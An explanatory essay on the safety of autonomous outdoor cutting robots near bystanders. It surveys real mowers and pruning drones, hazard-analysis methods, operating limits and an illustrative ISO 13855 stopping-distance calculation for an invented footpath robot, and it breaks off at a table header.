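# Safety of autonomous outdoor robots with cutting tools near people

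## Outdoor robots that cut, and what safety means for them

Outdoor cutting robots use a blade or saw to mow, prune or fell, at least partly without a person steering every movement. They work in gardens, parks, orchards and forests, and beside railways and power lines. Few of these places are fenced, so someone who knows nothing about the machine can walk up to it while the tool is running. Making such a machine safe means reducing the likelihood and severity of injury to the people who work with it and to passersby.

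Much of the work of making these robots safe resembles safety work on other machinery. Builders list what can go wrong and prepare a response to each item. But events that nobody listed also happen around hedges and footpaths, and a robot can mistake one listed event for another and respond wrongly. If most of the danger comes from such events, careful preparation offers limited protection, and builders have to rely more on supervision, barriers and caution about where they let the machine work.

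### Machines in use and on trial

Robot mowers are the most familiar of these machines. A garden mower crosses a lawn inside a boundary that its owner has set, usually with a buried wire or satellite positioning. The owner clears the lawn beforehand, changes the blades and frees the mower when it gets stuck. Commercial mowers are bigger and often work on land open to the public. Jack Morrison, chief executive of the American company Scythe Robotics, described his firm's self-driving electric mower in The Robot Report, a trade publication. He said it has eight cameras to handle the contrast between sun and shade, ultrasonic sensors as a second layer, and software that brakes the mower and stops the blades if there is any doubt that it can operate safely. People still bring such a mower to the site and choose where it works. Morrison was describing his own company's product, and he gave no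 figures for how often the mower stops or how often it fails to stop when it should.

A research group at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand is working on a harder job, trimming branches beside live power lines. It showed industry representatives a prototype drone with a chainsaw on 10 June 2025, according to the University of Canterbury's *Cutting edge Canterbury drone tech on show* (2025). The Otago Daily Times reported that the saw can cut through about 60 mm of dead wood, twice the limit of the group's earlier pruning tool. *Cutting-edge safety* (Fry, 2025) explains that a pilot with long experience flies the drone near a branch and taps the branch on a screen, and the software then takes over. DroneXL (2026) repeats project leader Richard Green's explanation that he automated this last stretch because flying a drone by hand so close to moving branches is very difficult. The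 pilot still chooses the branch and presumably also checks that nobody is standing under it. Green hoped to have a commercial version ready in 2026.

The Swedish company AirForestry builds a far larger aircraft for thinning, the removal of some young trees to give the others room to grow. Its six-rotor electric drone measures 6.2 metres across and weighs about 265 kg in flight with its harvesting tool, according to Forest Machine Magazine's *AirForestry's 20-Foot Drone Harvests Trees From Above Without Touching the Ground*. The drone positions itself above a tree and the tool grips the top. The tool then slides down the trunk under gravity, stripping the branches, before it cuts the trunk near the ground and grips it again. The drone then lifts the tree out to the roadside.

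Reports differ on how much of this work the drone has done alone. Wood Central's *Autonomous Drone Harvests its First Tree in World First for Forestry* (2026) opens with an investor's claim that the drone completed every step by itself in a working forest. The same article then reports that AirForestry, the company that the investor backs, describes two separate events. In one, the drone felled trees in a production forest, and in the other, it completed a whole harvest without human control. The newsletter Boreal Tech Brief reports that the harvest without human control took place on the company's test field, but also that the drone in the production forest found, delimbed and cut the tree on its own. According to the trade magazine Deals on Wheels, a ground control system supervises the drones. Four forest companies are now paying SEK 20 million for trials on their own land, but in SCA's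 *Thinning from above with drones*, a manager at one of them still calls the operator's move "from joystick control to supervision" a vision. Regular paid work is some way off, with the Swedish state forest company Sveaskog having agreed to buy thinning on 1,000 hectares a year starting in 2028.

Japan's largest passenger railway, JR East, already has a chainsaw machine in service, the least autonomous of the group. The company introduced it in March 2026 to paint the supports of overhead wires and fell trees that obstruct the line, work that people did before, according to its joint press release with West Japan Railway, *共創で進化する鉄道電気分野の「設備のスマートメンテナンス」や「工事業務の機械化・DX」* (2026). West Japan Railway had put a machine of this type to work in July 2024. Its operator sits in a cockpit on the truck, sees through the robot's cameras and moves arms that reach 12 metres up, according to The Star's *Japan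 deploys humanoid robot for railway maintenance* (2024). The Government of Japan's *Robots Inspired by Disaster* (2026) describes control sticks that pass the forces on the arms back to the operator's hands, and a robot that does not repeat pre-programmed movements. The headline of *Japan experiments with autonomous AI chainsaw-wielding robots* (Tyson) calls the robots autonomous, although the article explains that a human controls the saw remotely. In press coverage of these machines, "autonomous" can describe anything from harvesting without human control to autonomy that is only planned.

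*An autonomous robot for pruning modern, planar fruit trees* (You, Parayil and colleagues, 2022) describes an orchard trial of a robotic arm with electric shears, mounted on a utility vehicle. The trial took place on one overcast March day in Prosser, Washington, on sweet cherry trees grown flat along a sloping trellis. The pruning rule was simply to cut off the long side branches. At each stop, the arm moved its camera through 28 positions and the software marked points to cut. The shears then approached each point at 3 cm per second, guided first by the camera image and then by the force at the wrist. The software correctly detected 38 branches, and the robot cut 22 of them (58%). It found no acceptable path to six of the others and missed the remaining ten after three attempts each.

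In principle the system could run unattended, but in the trial people drove the vehicle, rejected wrong cutting points and stopped an approach when the shears were about to miss the branch or hit something else. They had many points to reject, because the software made 115 false detections and 38 correct ones, so about three in four proposed cuts were wrong. Of the false detections, 96 were fruiting spurs, short shoots that the grower wants to keep, and ten were trellis wires. You et al. attribute the spur errors to the camera being closer to the trees than in the training images, which made short spurs look long enough to be branches.

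Newer research on pruning drones still focuses largely on locating branches accurately. *Low-Cost Stereo Vision for Robust 3D Positioning of Thin Radiata Pine Branches* (2026) calls autonomous pruning inside the canopy "comparatively under-developed" and aims to locate branches as thin as 10 mm from one to two metres away with a single low-cost stereo camera. *Real-Time Branch-to-Tool Distance Estimation for Autonomous UAV Pruning* (2026) reports an error of about 12% at 2 m, or roughly 24 cm. The paper considers this accurate enough to plan an approach but calls for further refinement before the estimate is used to control the tool.

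### Why people want them

People want these machines because the work is dangerous for humans. Ohio State University Extension's *Tree Pruning, Trimming, and Felling Safety for Trainers and Supervisors* (2018), a training sheet for landscaping crews, lists the main hazards as falls, contact with overhead lines, handling chainsaws, and limbs falling on workers or bystanders. Climbing with ropes can be more dangerous than working from a lift because the position is unstable, the worker tires, and the saw can damage the rope. Felling also kills people, and logging has one of the highest fatality rates of any industry in the United States, according to Scientific American's *An Autonomous Logging Machine Could Make Forestry Safer*.

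Power lines make pruning more dangerous because the current usually stays on. Utilities will not cut a neighbourhood's power to trim a few branches, so crews prune beside live wires with long poles or climb up near them, as Green explained to RNZ (2025). The trees still need trimming, because those that grow too close to the lines are among the leading causes of power cuts, according to UK Power Networks' *Aero Prune*. *Aero Prune* describes a British project, due to finish at the end of September 2026, on whether drones with cutting tools can do this trimming safely.

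So the fair comparison for a pruning robot is with the crew that does the job today, including the risks of working with ladders and ropes. A robot that occasionally does harm could still be the better choice. But three complications make the comparison less simple than its promoters suggest.

Replacing a tree-pruning crew with a robot can change who bears the risk. The Ohio State sheet tells crews to inform the neighbours, put up signs and barricades, and have a colleague help control the falling branches. A robot spares the climber the danger, but the job of the colleague on the ground, who would have warned people walking under the tree, may also be cut to save money. Some of the risk then passes from paid workers who accepted it to strangers who did not. Green told the Otago Daily Times that pruning by drone is a significant improvement in health and safety. He based this on the poles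 and climbing that the drone makes unnecessary, and offered no accident counts.

Distance and autonomy also bring different benefits. The Japanese railway machine already keeps its operator away from falls and electric shock, while a person still decides every cut. Autonomy mainly reduces the need for labour, which is scarce in rail maintenance, orchards and landscaping. It also holds the Canterbury drone steady near moving branches, which a pilot can hardly do by hand. These are good reasons to automate, but they are separate from the reason to get people out of trees, and combining the two in a safety argument overstates what autonomy contributes.

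Finally, not all of these robots replace workers on ladders. AirForestry's drone would replace ground machines of 20 tonnes or more, whose drivers do not stand beside the saw, and the company argues for the drone mostly on the grounds that those machines damage soil and roots. An autonomous commercial mower replaces a person riding or walking behind a mower. In both trades, the safety gain for workers is likely to be smaller than in power-line pruning, so the same risk to passers-by is harder to justify.

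### What protects people from a factory robot

An ordinary industrial robot arm can kill a person, and factories have long known how to manage this danger. A fence surrounds the arm, and opening the gate cuts the power. The layout inside the fence is fixed, with the arm bolted to the floor and parts always arriving in the same place, and engineers know exactly how far the arm reaches. Only trained staff go in, after locking the power off.

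None of this requires the robot to recognise people, which is an advantage because a gate switch is far simpler than a camera and software that has to find them. Some factories let people work beside an arm without a fence, but they use slow, weak arms whose touch does no harm. That approach doesn't work for a running chain, because any contact with it causes injury.

In a factory, fences, a fixed floor plan and training help protect people from robots. Outdoors, that protection has to come largely from the robot's own perception. A crew can put barriers around one tree for an afternoon, but a machine working its way along two kilometres of path would need barriers that move with it. Morrison writes that detailed three-dimensional maps, which help cars on roads, are much less effective for a mower because the landscape keeps changing, and that mud can cover a camera in the middle of a job.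 The crew may be well trained, but passers-by have no training and nobody can require them to get it.

Outdoor robots lose the controlled conditions of a factory to varying degrees, and some builders restore part of them. You et al. describe earlier grapevine-pruning machines that towed a trailer over the vines and enclosed each plant completely to control the light, which would presumably also keep hands away from the blades. Their own robot had no enclosure, but it worked on flat trees with a simple pruning rule, and the team cut off protruding branches by hand before the trial. Scientific American describes a Swedish robot that collects felled logs by following a satellite-positioned path through a clear-cut area. It reports that natural stands in the United States would be harder for such machines, and Pedro La Hera, the roboticist who led the work, says logging may always need human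 oversight. A public footpath is among the more difficult settings, because the wood varies from tree to tree and people come and go as they like.

### An invented pruning robot beside a footpath

The machines above differ a good deal, and their makers publish few of the figures that a safety calculation needs, so the example here is an invented robot. Suppose a town council uses a battery-powered robot to cut back branches that hang over a public footpath. It drives along the edge of the path on a wheeled base, and its arm holds a small electric chainsaw. There is no fence, the path stays open, and walkers, dogs and children pass at unpredictable times. The numbers below are illustrative and describe no real product.

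| Quantity | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Travel speed of the robot | 1.0 m/s |
| Reach of the arm, to the tip of the saw | 2.0 m |
| Time to detect a person and react | 0.5 s |
| Further time to brake to a standstill | 0.5 s |
| Time the chain keeps moving after power-off | 1.0 s |
| Error in the robot's estimate of a person's position | 0.3 m |
| Walking speed of a person | 1.6 m/s |

None of these values is extreme. Half a second for detection and reaction is longer than the tenth of a second Morrison asks for between perception and action, but it gives the software time to confirm over several images that a shape is a person. The position error is close to the 24 cm error the drone researchers found for a branch at 2 m, though measuring the distance to a moving person is a different task. A speed of 1.6 m/s is a brisk walk, and runners, cyclists and a child chasing a ball move faster.

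### The terms, with a case for each

A *hazard* is a possible source of harm, such as the moving chain or the branch that falls after the cut. *Risk* combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, so the same hazard can carry different risks. A heavy branch falling onto a path would injure someone as badly at five in the morning as at noon, but someone is much more likely to be under it at noon. A *mitigation* is a measure taken in advance to lower the risk from a known hazard. For example, You and colleagues limited their shears to 3 cm per second, partly so that the people watching could follow the approach.

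*Operating limits* are the stated conditions in which a robot is meant to work, such as place, weather, slope and the presence of people. Engineers call these conditions the "operational design domain". AirForestry states that its drone is meant to work in temperatures down to minus 20 degrees, in rain and snow, and in gusts of up to 13 metres a second. For the footpath robot, the council would also have to limit how many people may be nearby, which would be harder than setting limits on weather.

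A *bystander* is a person near the robot who is neither involved in its work nor trained for it, like the man with the headphones. A *supervisor* watches one or more robots, on site or from a distance, and can stop or direct them. A council employee who watches three pruning robots on a screen, with a stop button for each, would be a supervisor. JR East's operator does more than supervise, because the machine cuts only when the operator's hands move. The *exclusion zone* is the area that must be free of people while the tool runs. The Ohio State sheet gives a minimum distance of twice the length of the tree during felling, so the zone for a 10-metre tree is a circle at least 40 metres across. If the tree is beside a footpath, a zone of that size will nearly always include the path.

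Three further terms concern stopping. *Run-down time* is the time a blade or chain keeps moving after its power goes off. For the footpath robot it is 1.0 s, during which a walker covers 1.6 m. A *fallback* is the prepared action a robot takes when it cannot safely continue its task. The Scythe mower's fallback is to brake and stop the blades. A successful fallback brings the robot to a *safe state*, in which it can remain without endangering anyone. A mower standing still on level ground with its blades stopped is usually in a safe state. Road engineers use the related term "minimal risk condition" for vehicles, and a car that halts in a fast lane has not reached one. A 265 kg drone hovering with a tree in its grip is not in a safe state either, because its battery is running down.

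A robot's *script* is the set of situations its builders foresaw, each with a response they wrote or trained. For example, the footpath robot's script might tell it to stop the chain and hold the arm still if a person comes near. A situation is *outside the script* if the robot has no prepared response, or if it mistakes the situation for a different one and responds wrongly. The builders may not have prepared a response for a walker who tries to help by pulling on a half-cut branch. They may have prepared a good response for children, but the robot won't use it if a child crouches behind the leaves and the software classifies the shape as foliage.

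The errors in the orchard were like the one with the child. In the training images, You and colleagues had given spurs their own class and grouped wires with posts and ribbons as non-branch objects. They had therefore foreseen both, but the software still mistook 106 spurs and wires for branches. A situation can thus fall outside the script even when the people who wrote the script foresaw it. The spurs are also an example of *out-of-distribution* input, which differs from a learned system's training data in a way that can make the system's output unreliable. The spurs themselves were ordinary, and only the distance of the camera had changed.

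A *runtime monitor* is software that checks, while the robot works, whether the assumptions behind its behaviour still hold. A simple example is a routine that detects mud on a camera, which Morrison considers necessary. A monitor in the orchard could have compared the distance to the trellis with the distances in the training images and raised an alarm before the first wrong proposal, but only if someone had anticipated that distance would matter.

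## Listing the hazards in advance, and what the list leaves out

### The standard procedure

Designing a safe machine normally begins with a list of what could go wrong. The international standard ISO 12100, which covers machinery of all kinds, sets out the steps. Designers first state the machine's limits, including its purpose, its users, where it will run and the misuse they can reasonably expect. They then list the hazards within those limits for every stage of the machine's life, from setup to repair. They estimate the risk from each hazard and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, they try to design the hazard out. If they can't, they guard against it, and they warn people about any remaining risk.

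*From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment* (Belzile, Wanang-Siyapdjie and colleagues, 2025) follows much the same steps for a small wheeled robot on a construction site. It scores each risk on how severe the injury would be, how often and how long people are exposed, how likely the harmful event is, and whether the person could still avoid or limit the harm. The last factor matters a good deal for a robot on a public path. A walker wearing headphones and facing the other way won't step back in time, as a groundsman who works beside the saw every day might, so the same chain gets a higher risk score when bystanders are around.

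The table below shows a possible first list of hazards for the council's footpath robot. The ratings are illustrative and describe the risk on a path that stays open, before any safety measures.

| Hazard | Severity | Likelihood | Main measure | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running chain touches a passer-by | Very high | High | Stop the chain and hold the arm still when a person comes near | Guard |
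| Cut branch falls onto the path | High | High | Grip the branch before cutting and lower it to the ground | Design |
| Chain breaks and throws metal | High | Low | Shield around the saw | Guard |
| Saw kicks back and swings the arm | High | Medium | Arm too stiff and heavy for the saw to throw | Design |
| Wheeled base runs into someone | Medium | Medium | Low speed, and a bumper that stops the wheels on contact | Design and guard |
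| Robot tips over on the verge | High | Low | Wide wheelbase, and no work on steep ground | Design and operating limits |
| Arm touches an overhead cable | Very high | Low | Leave stretches with cables off the route | Operating limits |
| Crew member clears a jammed chain | High | Medium | Training, and a rule to unplug the battery first | Warning |

Engineers prefer design measures because they work no matter who is nearby. A gripped branch does not fall on a person below, even if the robot has not detected them. The measure against the running chain is weaker because it depends on the robot detecting the person, yet it has to address the largest risk in the table. Designing that hazard out is hardly possible, because any chain that can cut a branch can also cut a person. Warnings are the weakest measure on a footpath, because most passers-by will never see the manual.

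Safety measures can also create hazards, so Belzile and colleagues repeat the whole assessment after choosing them. For example, gripping the branch keeps it off the path, but the robot then holds its weight at the end of a two-metre arm, which raises the risk of tipping over. A careful team would rate the tipping hazard again.

The whole procedure depends on the left-hand column of the table, because a hazard that is not listed there gets no rating and no protective measure, except by luck.

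### Encounters unrelated to the task

Researchers at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory ran into this problem while analysing a robot waiter (Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues, 2014, *Environmental Hazard Analysis*). They began with a conventional method. They broke the waiter's job into steps, such as taking an order and picking up a drink, then applied a fixed set of guidewords to the steps in six sessions in spring 2011. With these guidewords, a team considers what happens if a function does not occur, occurs when it should not, comes too early or too late, or has a value that is obviously or subtly wrong.

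For the step of picking up a drink, the method identified sensible hazards, such as the arm driving into the table or the gripper holding a cup too weakly and dropping it. The same questions would help with the footpath robot. For the step "cut the branch", a team would ask what happens if the chain starts while the arm is still swinging into place, or if the saw cuts five centimetres from the mark.

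All these failures start inside the robot, but the Bristol team found that its discussions kept turning to the robot's surroundings. If the robot waiter crossed the room too fast, the harm depended on what it hit, which might be a chair or a child. The guidewords did not prompt anyone to ask what else might be in the room, so the analysis covered only the parts of the surroundings that belonged to the job, like the customer and the bar. Dogramadzi and colleagues saw the same gap in published work. One hazard analysis of a robot that helps people stand up and walk recorded no hazards from anything in the room unrelated to that task. They also warn that a manufacturer using a tidy set of guidewords can wrongly believe its assessment is complete.

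The Bristol team calls the missing encounters "non-mission interactions". They are not part of the robot's job, but it has to get through them without causing harm. A footpath robot will have many of these: a dog may run off with a cut branch, a van may park across the verge, or somebody may stop to film. Breaking down the pruning task won't identify them because they have nothing to do with pruning. The team suspected that such encounters could account for most of what an autonomous robot has to handle. A driverless railway avoids them by keeping everything else off the track.

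Their alternative is to survey the surroundings before analysing the task. The team works through three classes: features of the environment (terrain, surfaces, light and weather), obstacles and simple objects, and agents, which are things that move with a purpose (people, animals, other robots and simpler automatic machines). The method sorts obstacles by shape into points, lines, surfaces and volumes, because every object has some shape but a list of named objects would never be complete. For each item, the team asks how the robot should interact with it, how that interaction could fail, what harm would follow and what would prevent it.

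For the footpath, the word "lines" might suggest a dog lead stretched across the path between a dog and its owner. The lead is thin, hard for a camera to see, and attached to a person at one end. An analysis of how to cut branches would probably not identify this hazard.

However, there is little evidence that the survey works. In the first trial, a group of four spent less than two hours on the robot waiter. Another group tried the method on a search-and-rescue robot, but the paper reports that the lack of rescue experience made that project difficult to analyse. The most extensive trial was a master's project on a guide robot for a care home, and the student drew up the list by brainstorming, without surveying an actual home. Participants said the method made them consider issues they might otherwise have missed. Nobody completed a full analysis or counted how many more hazards the survey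 found than the conventional method.

Dogramadzi and colleagues argue that their main classes leave nothing out. This is plausible, but the entries within a class can still be incomplete. "Humans" covers everyone who will ever use the path but doesn't specify what they will do there. They accept this and leave it to the analysts to supply examples. For a simple robot with a few tasks in a predictable place, they believe designers could show that they had taken all reasonable steps to identify the hazards. As tasks and places multiply, listing the encounters by hand becomes too expensive, and designers of more sophisticated robots could no longer credibly make that claim. Dogramadzi and colleagues think such a robot would have to identify new features of its surroundings while it works.

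### Listing what is allowed instead

Another approach is to list the conditions in which the robot may work and exclude everything else. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the German farm machinery company CLAAS and two universities, proposes such a framework for autonomous farm machines. It sorts the conditions into four categories: the scenery, such as fields and crops; the environment, mainly weather and light; moving objects, including people; and the work process itself. The process has its own category because farm machines change their surroundings as they work. For example, cutting turns a 70 cm crop into 20 cm stubble. The footpath robot also changes the hedge it cuts, so a map made in the morning may be wrong by noon.

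The engineers then write scenarios and compare them with the limits. If a scenario includes a condition that the machine cannot handle, they tighten the limits and repeat the process until they find no more scenarios that would change the limits. Felske and colleagues demonstrate this with an imaginary tractor that loosens the soil. Their first version allows it to work on any field in Europe. A scenario in the Austrian foothills leads them to exclude slopes above 10%, and a pedestrian crossing a snowy field leads them to exclude snow. In a later round, they require at least 50 metres of visibility and restrict the area to Germany, because collecting data on all of Europe's conditions would be too complex.

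The framework excludes anything that the limits do not mention. This does not fully solve the problem of the incomplete list, because once the limits mention a category, they include every variety of it that the engineers did not explicitly rule out. This second rule saves the engineers from describing every permitted tractor by colour and size, but it also means that a council that writes "people may be present" has admitted a child on a parent's shoulders and a man carrying a ladder. In the paper's example of a combine harvester, the list gains a separate entry for people carrying objects only because somebody thought of a scenario with spectators under umbrellas.

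Another scenario in the paper has a very tall person standing at the edge of the field, half hidden by crop residue. The engineers exclude people of two metres or more because the imagined software could classify them as trees. This closes the gap on paper, but tall people will still turn up in the field, and the machine cannot apply the limit if it classifies them as trees. An exclusion helps much less when the excluded condition itself causes the detection error than when the robot or its crew can check the condition independently, as with a slope sensor or a weather forecast.

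The examples are invented and deliberately simple, so they show how the framework operates but not how complete a real set of limits would be. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies, where participants also named the completeness of the operating domain and its boundaries as a challenge. Those discussing a robot that inspects railway lines added that human-operated systems often cope better with trespassers.

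### Four ways out of the script

ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, offers a way to think about what the list leaves out. It deals with harm that occurs when a vehicle does the wrong thing even though nothing has broken and the software runs as designed. It divides situations by whether the developers know about them and whether the vehicle handles them safely.

For the footpath robot, a walker approaching in good light should be a known and safe situation. Low sun that blinds the camera is known and unsafe, until the builders add another sensor or stop the robot working at that hour. Many unknown situations are harmless, like a kite flying two fields away. The worrying ones are unknown and unsafe. Developers try to find these through analysis and testing, then make them safe by changing the robot or narrowing its operating limits. They never find them all, so they have to argue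 that the remaining risk is low enough.

This division is about what the developers know, but a robot can also go wrong in a situation they know well, as the orchard robot did with spurs and wires. The footpath robot could depart from its planned behavior in four distinct ways.

The list may leave out a hazard that nobody thought of, and such a hazard can arise even when every step of the robot's script goes as planned. For example, a resident might have tied one end of a washing line to a branch. When the robot grips the branch, cuts it and lowers it, it drags the line across the path at the height of a cyclist's neck.

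A listed situation may also go beyond the range that the builders assumed. For example, they prepared for people approaching at up to 2 m/s, which covers walkers, but a cyclist arrives at 6 m/s. Stopping the chain is still the right response, but the robot starts to stop it at a distance set for walkers, which is too short for a cyclist.

Trouble can also come from a new combination of listed situations. The builders tested the robot separately on wet leaves, on a slope and braking for a person, and it passed each test. But when it brakes for a person on a slope covered with wet leaves, it slides towards them. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because twenty conditions form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

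Finally, the robot may misidentify a listed situation. Suppose a woman behind a hedge raises her arm to hold a branch away from her face. Her forearm is about as thick as the branches the robot looks for, so the software marks it for cutting.

These cases call for different remedies. An environmental survey might reveal the washing line, because it makes a team think about lines. Testing against scenarios, as in the agricultural framework, can expose an assumed range that is too narrow. A longer list would do little to protect the woman behind the hedge, who was already on it. Protecting her requires better perception, or a barrier that doesn't depend on perception. Real incidents may combine several of these problems. For example, the tall man at the edge of the field exceeds the assumed range of heights, so the software classifies him as a tree.

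### Why the unlisted might be the main danger

The argument that the main danger comes from unlisted hazards has four premises. The simplest is that builders act on the hazards they list. Every hazard in the table above has a safety measure, and the standard procedure continues until no unacceptable risk remains. But a measure can fail, as when a tired worker forgets the rule in the last row about unplugging a battery.

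If measures reduce the listed risks, the remaining danger should be concentrated in the situations without measures. Some invented figures show when this is true. Suppose the footpath robot works 1,000 hours a year and a person comes near it ten times an hour, which makes 10,000 ordinary encounters. It also meets five situations a year that nobody listed, and responds dangerously to one of them, meaning that the saw runs where it could reach someone, whether or not anybody is hurt.

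| Dangerous responses to ordinary encounters | Per year, listed | Per year, unlisted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 1 |

With a crude robot, ordinary encounters cause most of the danger because there are so many of them. Unlisted situations cause most of it only after the builders have become very good at handling the ordinary ones, so the claim is more likely to hold for a mature machine than for an early prototype. The orchard robot of You and colleagues, whose software proposed three wrong cuts for every right one, would have been dangerous to bystanders in situations that were clearly on its list.

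The table counts only situations that nobody listed. If the robot mistakes an ordinary walker for a bush, that failure belongs in the middle column, although it also lies outside the script as defined here. Many of the failures in that column may be like this. The claim therefore has a narrow version, in which the danger comes from situations nobody thought of, and a broad version that adds the ones the robot gets wrong. The broad version is much easier to defend but less surprising, since it partly amounts to saying that robots are dangerous when their perception fails.

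The third premise is that a list of outdoor hazards can never be complete. *Pioneering Situation-aware Autonomy and Safety for Off-Highway Machinery in Unpredictable Terrain*, a white paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, states that unforeseen situations arise frequently off-road and that the number of possible combinations leads to a vast set of rules even for simple surroundings. The white paper gives no counts, and the institute works on adaptive systems that would solve this problem, so these claims are informed opinion more than measurement.

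Philip Koopman, an American engineer who works on self-driving car safety, has given the best-known reason to expect an endless list of hazards. There can be so many kinds of rare situations that together they occur quite often, even though each kind hardly ever does. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. Builders can therefore fix the hazards they find and still make almost no progress.

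A calculation with made-up numbers shows why. Suppose the footpath robot meets an unlisted situation once every 100 hours on average. That rate could come from ten kinds of situation, each occurring once in 1,000 hours, or from 10,000 kinds, each occurring once in a million hours. The council tests the robot for 3,000 hours, and the builders permanently fix how the robot handles each kind of situation the first time that kind occurs.

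If situations occur at random and independently, the share of kinds that have not yet appeared after t hours is about e^(−t/m), where m is the average number of hours between two occurrences of the same kind. With ten kinds, the share after 3,000 hours is e^(−3), or about 5%, so the rate of unlisted situations falls from one every 100 hours to about one every 2,000. With 10,000 kinds, the share is e^(−0.003), or 99.7%, so the robot still meets a new situation about every 100 hours after the builders have met and fixed about thirty.

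I know of no published figures for pruning robots that would settle which of these worlds is closer to a real footpath, but test records can give a rough estimate of how many kinds remain unseen. The heavy-tail argument is weaker for slow machines because, although situations may be endless, the robot doesn't need a different response to each. The rule "stop the chain if anything other than a plant is within five metres" covers dogs, prams, umbrellas and many things that no one has thought of.

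A general rule of this kind weakens the argument considerably, but it has limits. The robot must approach plants to prune them, so it has to tell a plant from everything else, and it can fail to do so, as with the woman's forearm. Stopping must also be safe, and a prepared stop can go wrong. In 2023, a driverless car of the American company Cruise dragged a pedestrian while pulling over. Finally, Fraunhofer IESE describes worst-case assumptions as over-restrictive, and a robot that stops for anything unusual beside a busy path may prune very little.

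The last premise is that even a brief error with a running saw can injure someone. A robot vacuum cleaner that mistakes a foot for a chair leg bumps into it and turns away, but the footpath robot's chain injures on first contact and keeps moving for a second after the power goes off. The premise is true, but it applies equally to listed and unlisted situations, so it makes every mistake more serious without increasing the share of the danger that comes from unlisted ones.

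### Injuries from situations that everyone foresaw

Injury reports are the best reason to doubt the claim. The Austrian safety board KFV and an animal welfare association have warned about robot mowers. According to Kleine Zeitung's *Mähroboter boomen, Zahl der verletzten und getöteten Tiere steigt*, a robot mower injured a three-month-old child's hand in 2025. In 2024, an eleven-month-old boy needed an operation after a mower injured his foot. The board found both cases by monitoring the media and describes such accidents as rare but severe.

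A small child on the lawn is one of the most foreseeable hazards for a garden mower. The board explains that small children move close to the ground and that the sensors do not always detect small or flat obstacles well enough. It advises families to run the mower only when the children are out of the garden, for example at school.

The warning about animals also suggests that listing a hazard does not ensure that anyone deals with it. Hedgehogs roll up when they sense danger, which does not protect them from blades, and many mowers run in the evening and at night, when hedgehogs look for food. The welfare association recommends leaving mowers off between 7 pm and 7 am. The danger is well known and following this advice takes almost no effort, yet the association says that the number of injured and killed animals is rising as sales grow.

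If larger machines follow this pattern, builders should put most of their effort into detecting people, stopping the blade and keeping people away, rather than into looking for washing lines.

Defenders of the claim can reply that a foreseen situation may still have an outcome the script did not plan for. If the mower did not detect the infant, it failed to recognise a listed situation and treated an occupied lawn as an empty one. If it detected the child but the blades took too long to stop, the script was inadequate. If it had no means of detecting a child lying on the grass, its makers were relying on the parents to follow a warning. It is unclear from the newspaper's account of the two cases which of these happened.

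This reply defends only the broad version of the claim. The infants are evidence against the narrow version, because the hazard of children on lawns had been foreseen. The reply also risks making the claim untestable, because almost any robot accident can be redescribed afterwards as a failure of recognition. To test the claim, investigators would need the robot's logs, and should count a case as misrecognition only if the logs show that the robot classified the situation as something it was not.

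Experience with robots in gardens may also be a poor guide to the hazards on footpaths. A household knows who uses its lawn and can clear people off it before mowing, but the council's robot meets strangers all day. It is reasonable to expect more of its problems to come from hazards nobody listed, though no injury data in the Austrian warning supports this.

Two press cases cannot provide an injury rate, because that would require the number of robot mowers in use and the hours they run. They are also not a fair sample, because a newspaper is more likely to report an injured baby than an adult's cut finger. The warning includes a larger figure, about 920 people a year treated in hospital, but this covers injuries from lawnmowers in general, including the ones people push or ride, with no separate count for robots.

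Accident records also tend to understate how many hazards were missing from the list. Once a washing line has hurt a cyclist, it looks like something the builders should have thought of, and the next team will put it on its list. To find out whether a hazard was listed at the time, an investigator would have to check the list as it stood before the robot went to work.

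## Detecting people and stopping the tool in time

When a robot mower injures a child on the lawn, either it did not detect the child or its blades did not stop soon enough. The footpath robot can injure a walker for the same two reasons. Timing is easier to analyse, because a few speeds and delays determine how far away the robot's sensors must be able to detect a person.

### From the first signal to a still chain

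Suppose a walker comes round a bend while the robot is cutting. A sensor has to receive light, a laser echo or a radio echo from the walker. Software then has to classify the signal as a person, or at least as something other than a plant. It usually waits until several images give the same result, because the robot would get little cutting done if it stopped for every moving shadow. A controller determines whether the person is close enough to require a stop and, if so, cuts the power to the saw and brakes the wheels. The software can do nothing more during the time it takes the wheels to stop and the chain to run down.

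The invented robot cuts the power 0.5 s after the walker comes into view. The wheels stop 0.5 s after the power cut and the chain stops 1.0 s after it, so the chain can injure someone for a total of 1.5 s. A faster computer cannot shorten the chain's run-down, which takes up two-thirds of that time.

### How far away the robot must notice someone

The international standard ISO 13855 turns delays like these into a distance. Its current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), defines the *separation distance* as the minimum distance between a hazard and the point where a protective device reacts, so that nobody can reach the hazard before it ends. This edition added a calculation for machines that move towards a person whose direction of approach is unknown. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a manufacturer of safety equipment, gives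 the formula:

S = (K × T) + D_DS + S_M + Z

K is the person's speed, which the standard sets at 1.6 m/s for walking. T is the time from when the sensor reacts until the hazard ends, and designers who measure it use the highest of ten measurements. D_DS is how far a hand or foot can get past the safeguard before the safeguard reacts. S_M is the distance the machine travels, and Z covers allowances such as measurement error.

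For the footpath robot, K × T is 1.6 × 1.5, or 2.4 m. The robot travels 0.5 m at 1.0 m/s during the 0.5 s of detection and reaction, then another 0.25 m while braking evenly to a stop, so S_M is 0.75 m. Z is the 0.3 m error in the person's position. D_DS is zero if the robot measures the distance to the nearest part of the body, including an outstretched hand. If it measured to the trunk, D_DS would have to include the length of an arm.

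These terms add up to 3.45 m, which the standard requires to be measured from the edge of the hazard zone. The saw can swing anywhere within 2.0 m of the robot, so the robot has to react when the person is 5.45 m away. The standard also requires a separate calculation for each hazard. The wheeled base stops after 1.0 s, so the distance for a collision with it is 1.6 + 0.75 + 0.3 = 2.65 m. The saw's longer distance therefore covers the base as well.

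The next table repeats the calculation for faster people, with the robot either driving as it cuts or parked. All values are illustrative.

| Person approaching | Speed | Distance needed, robot parked | Distance needed, robot driving |
|---|---|---|---|
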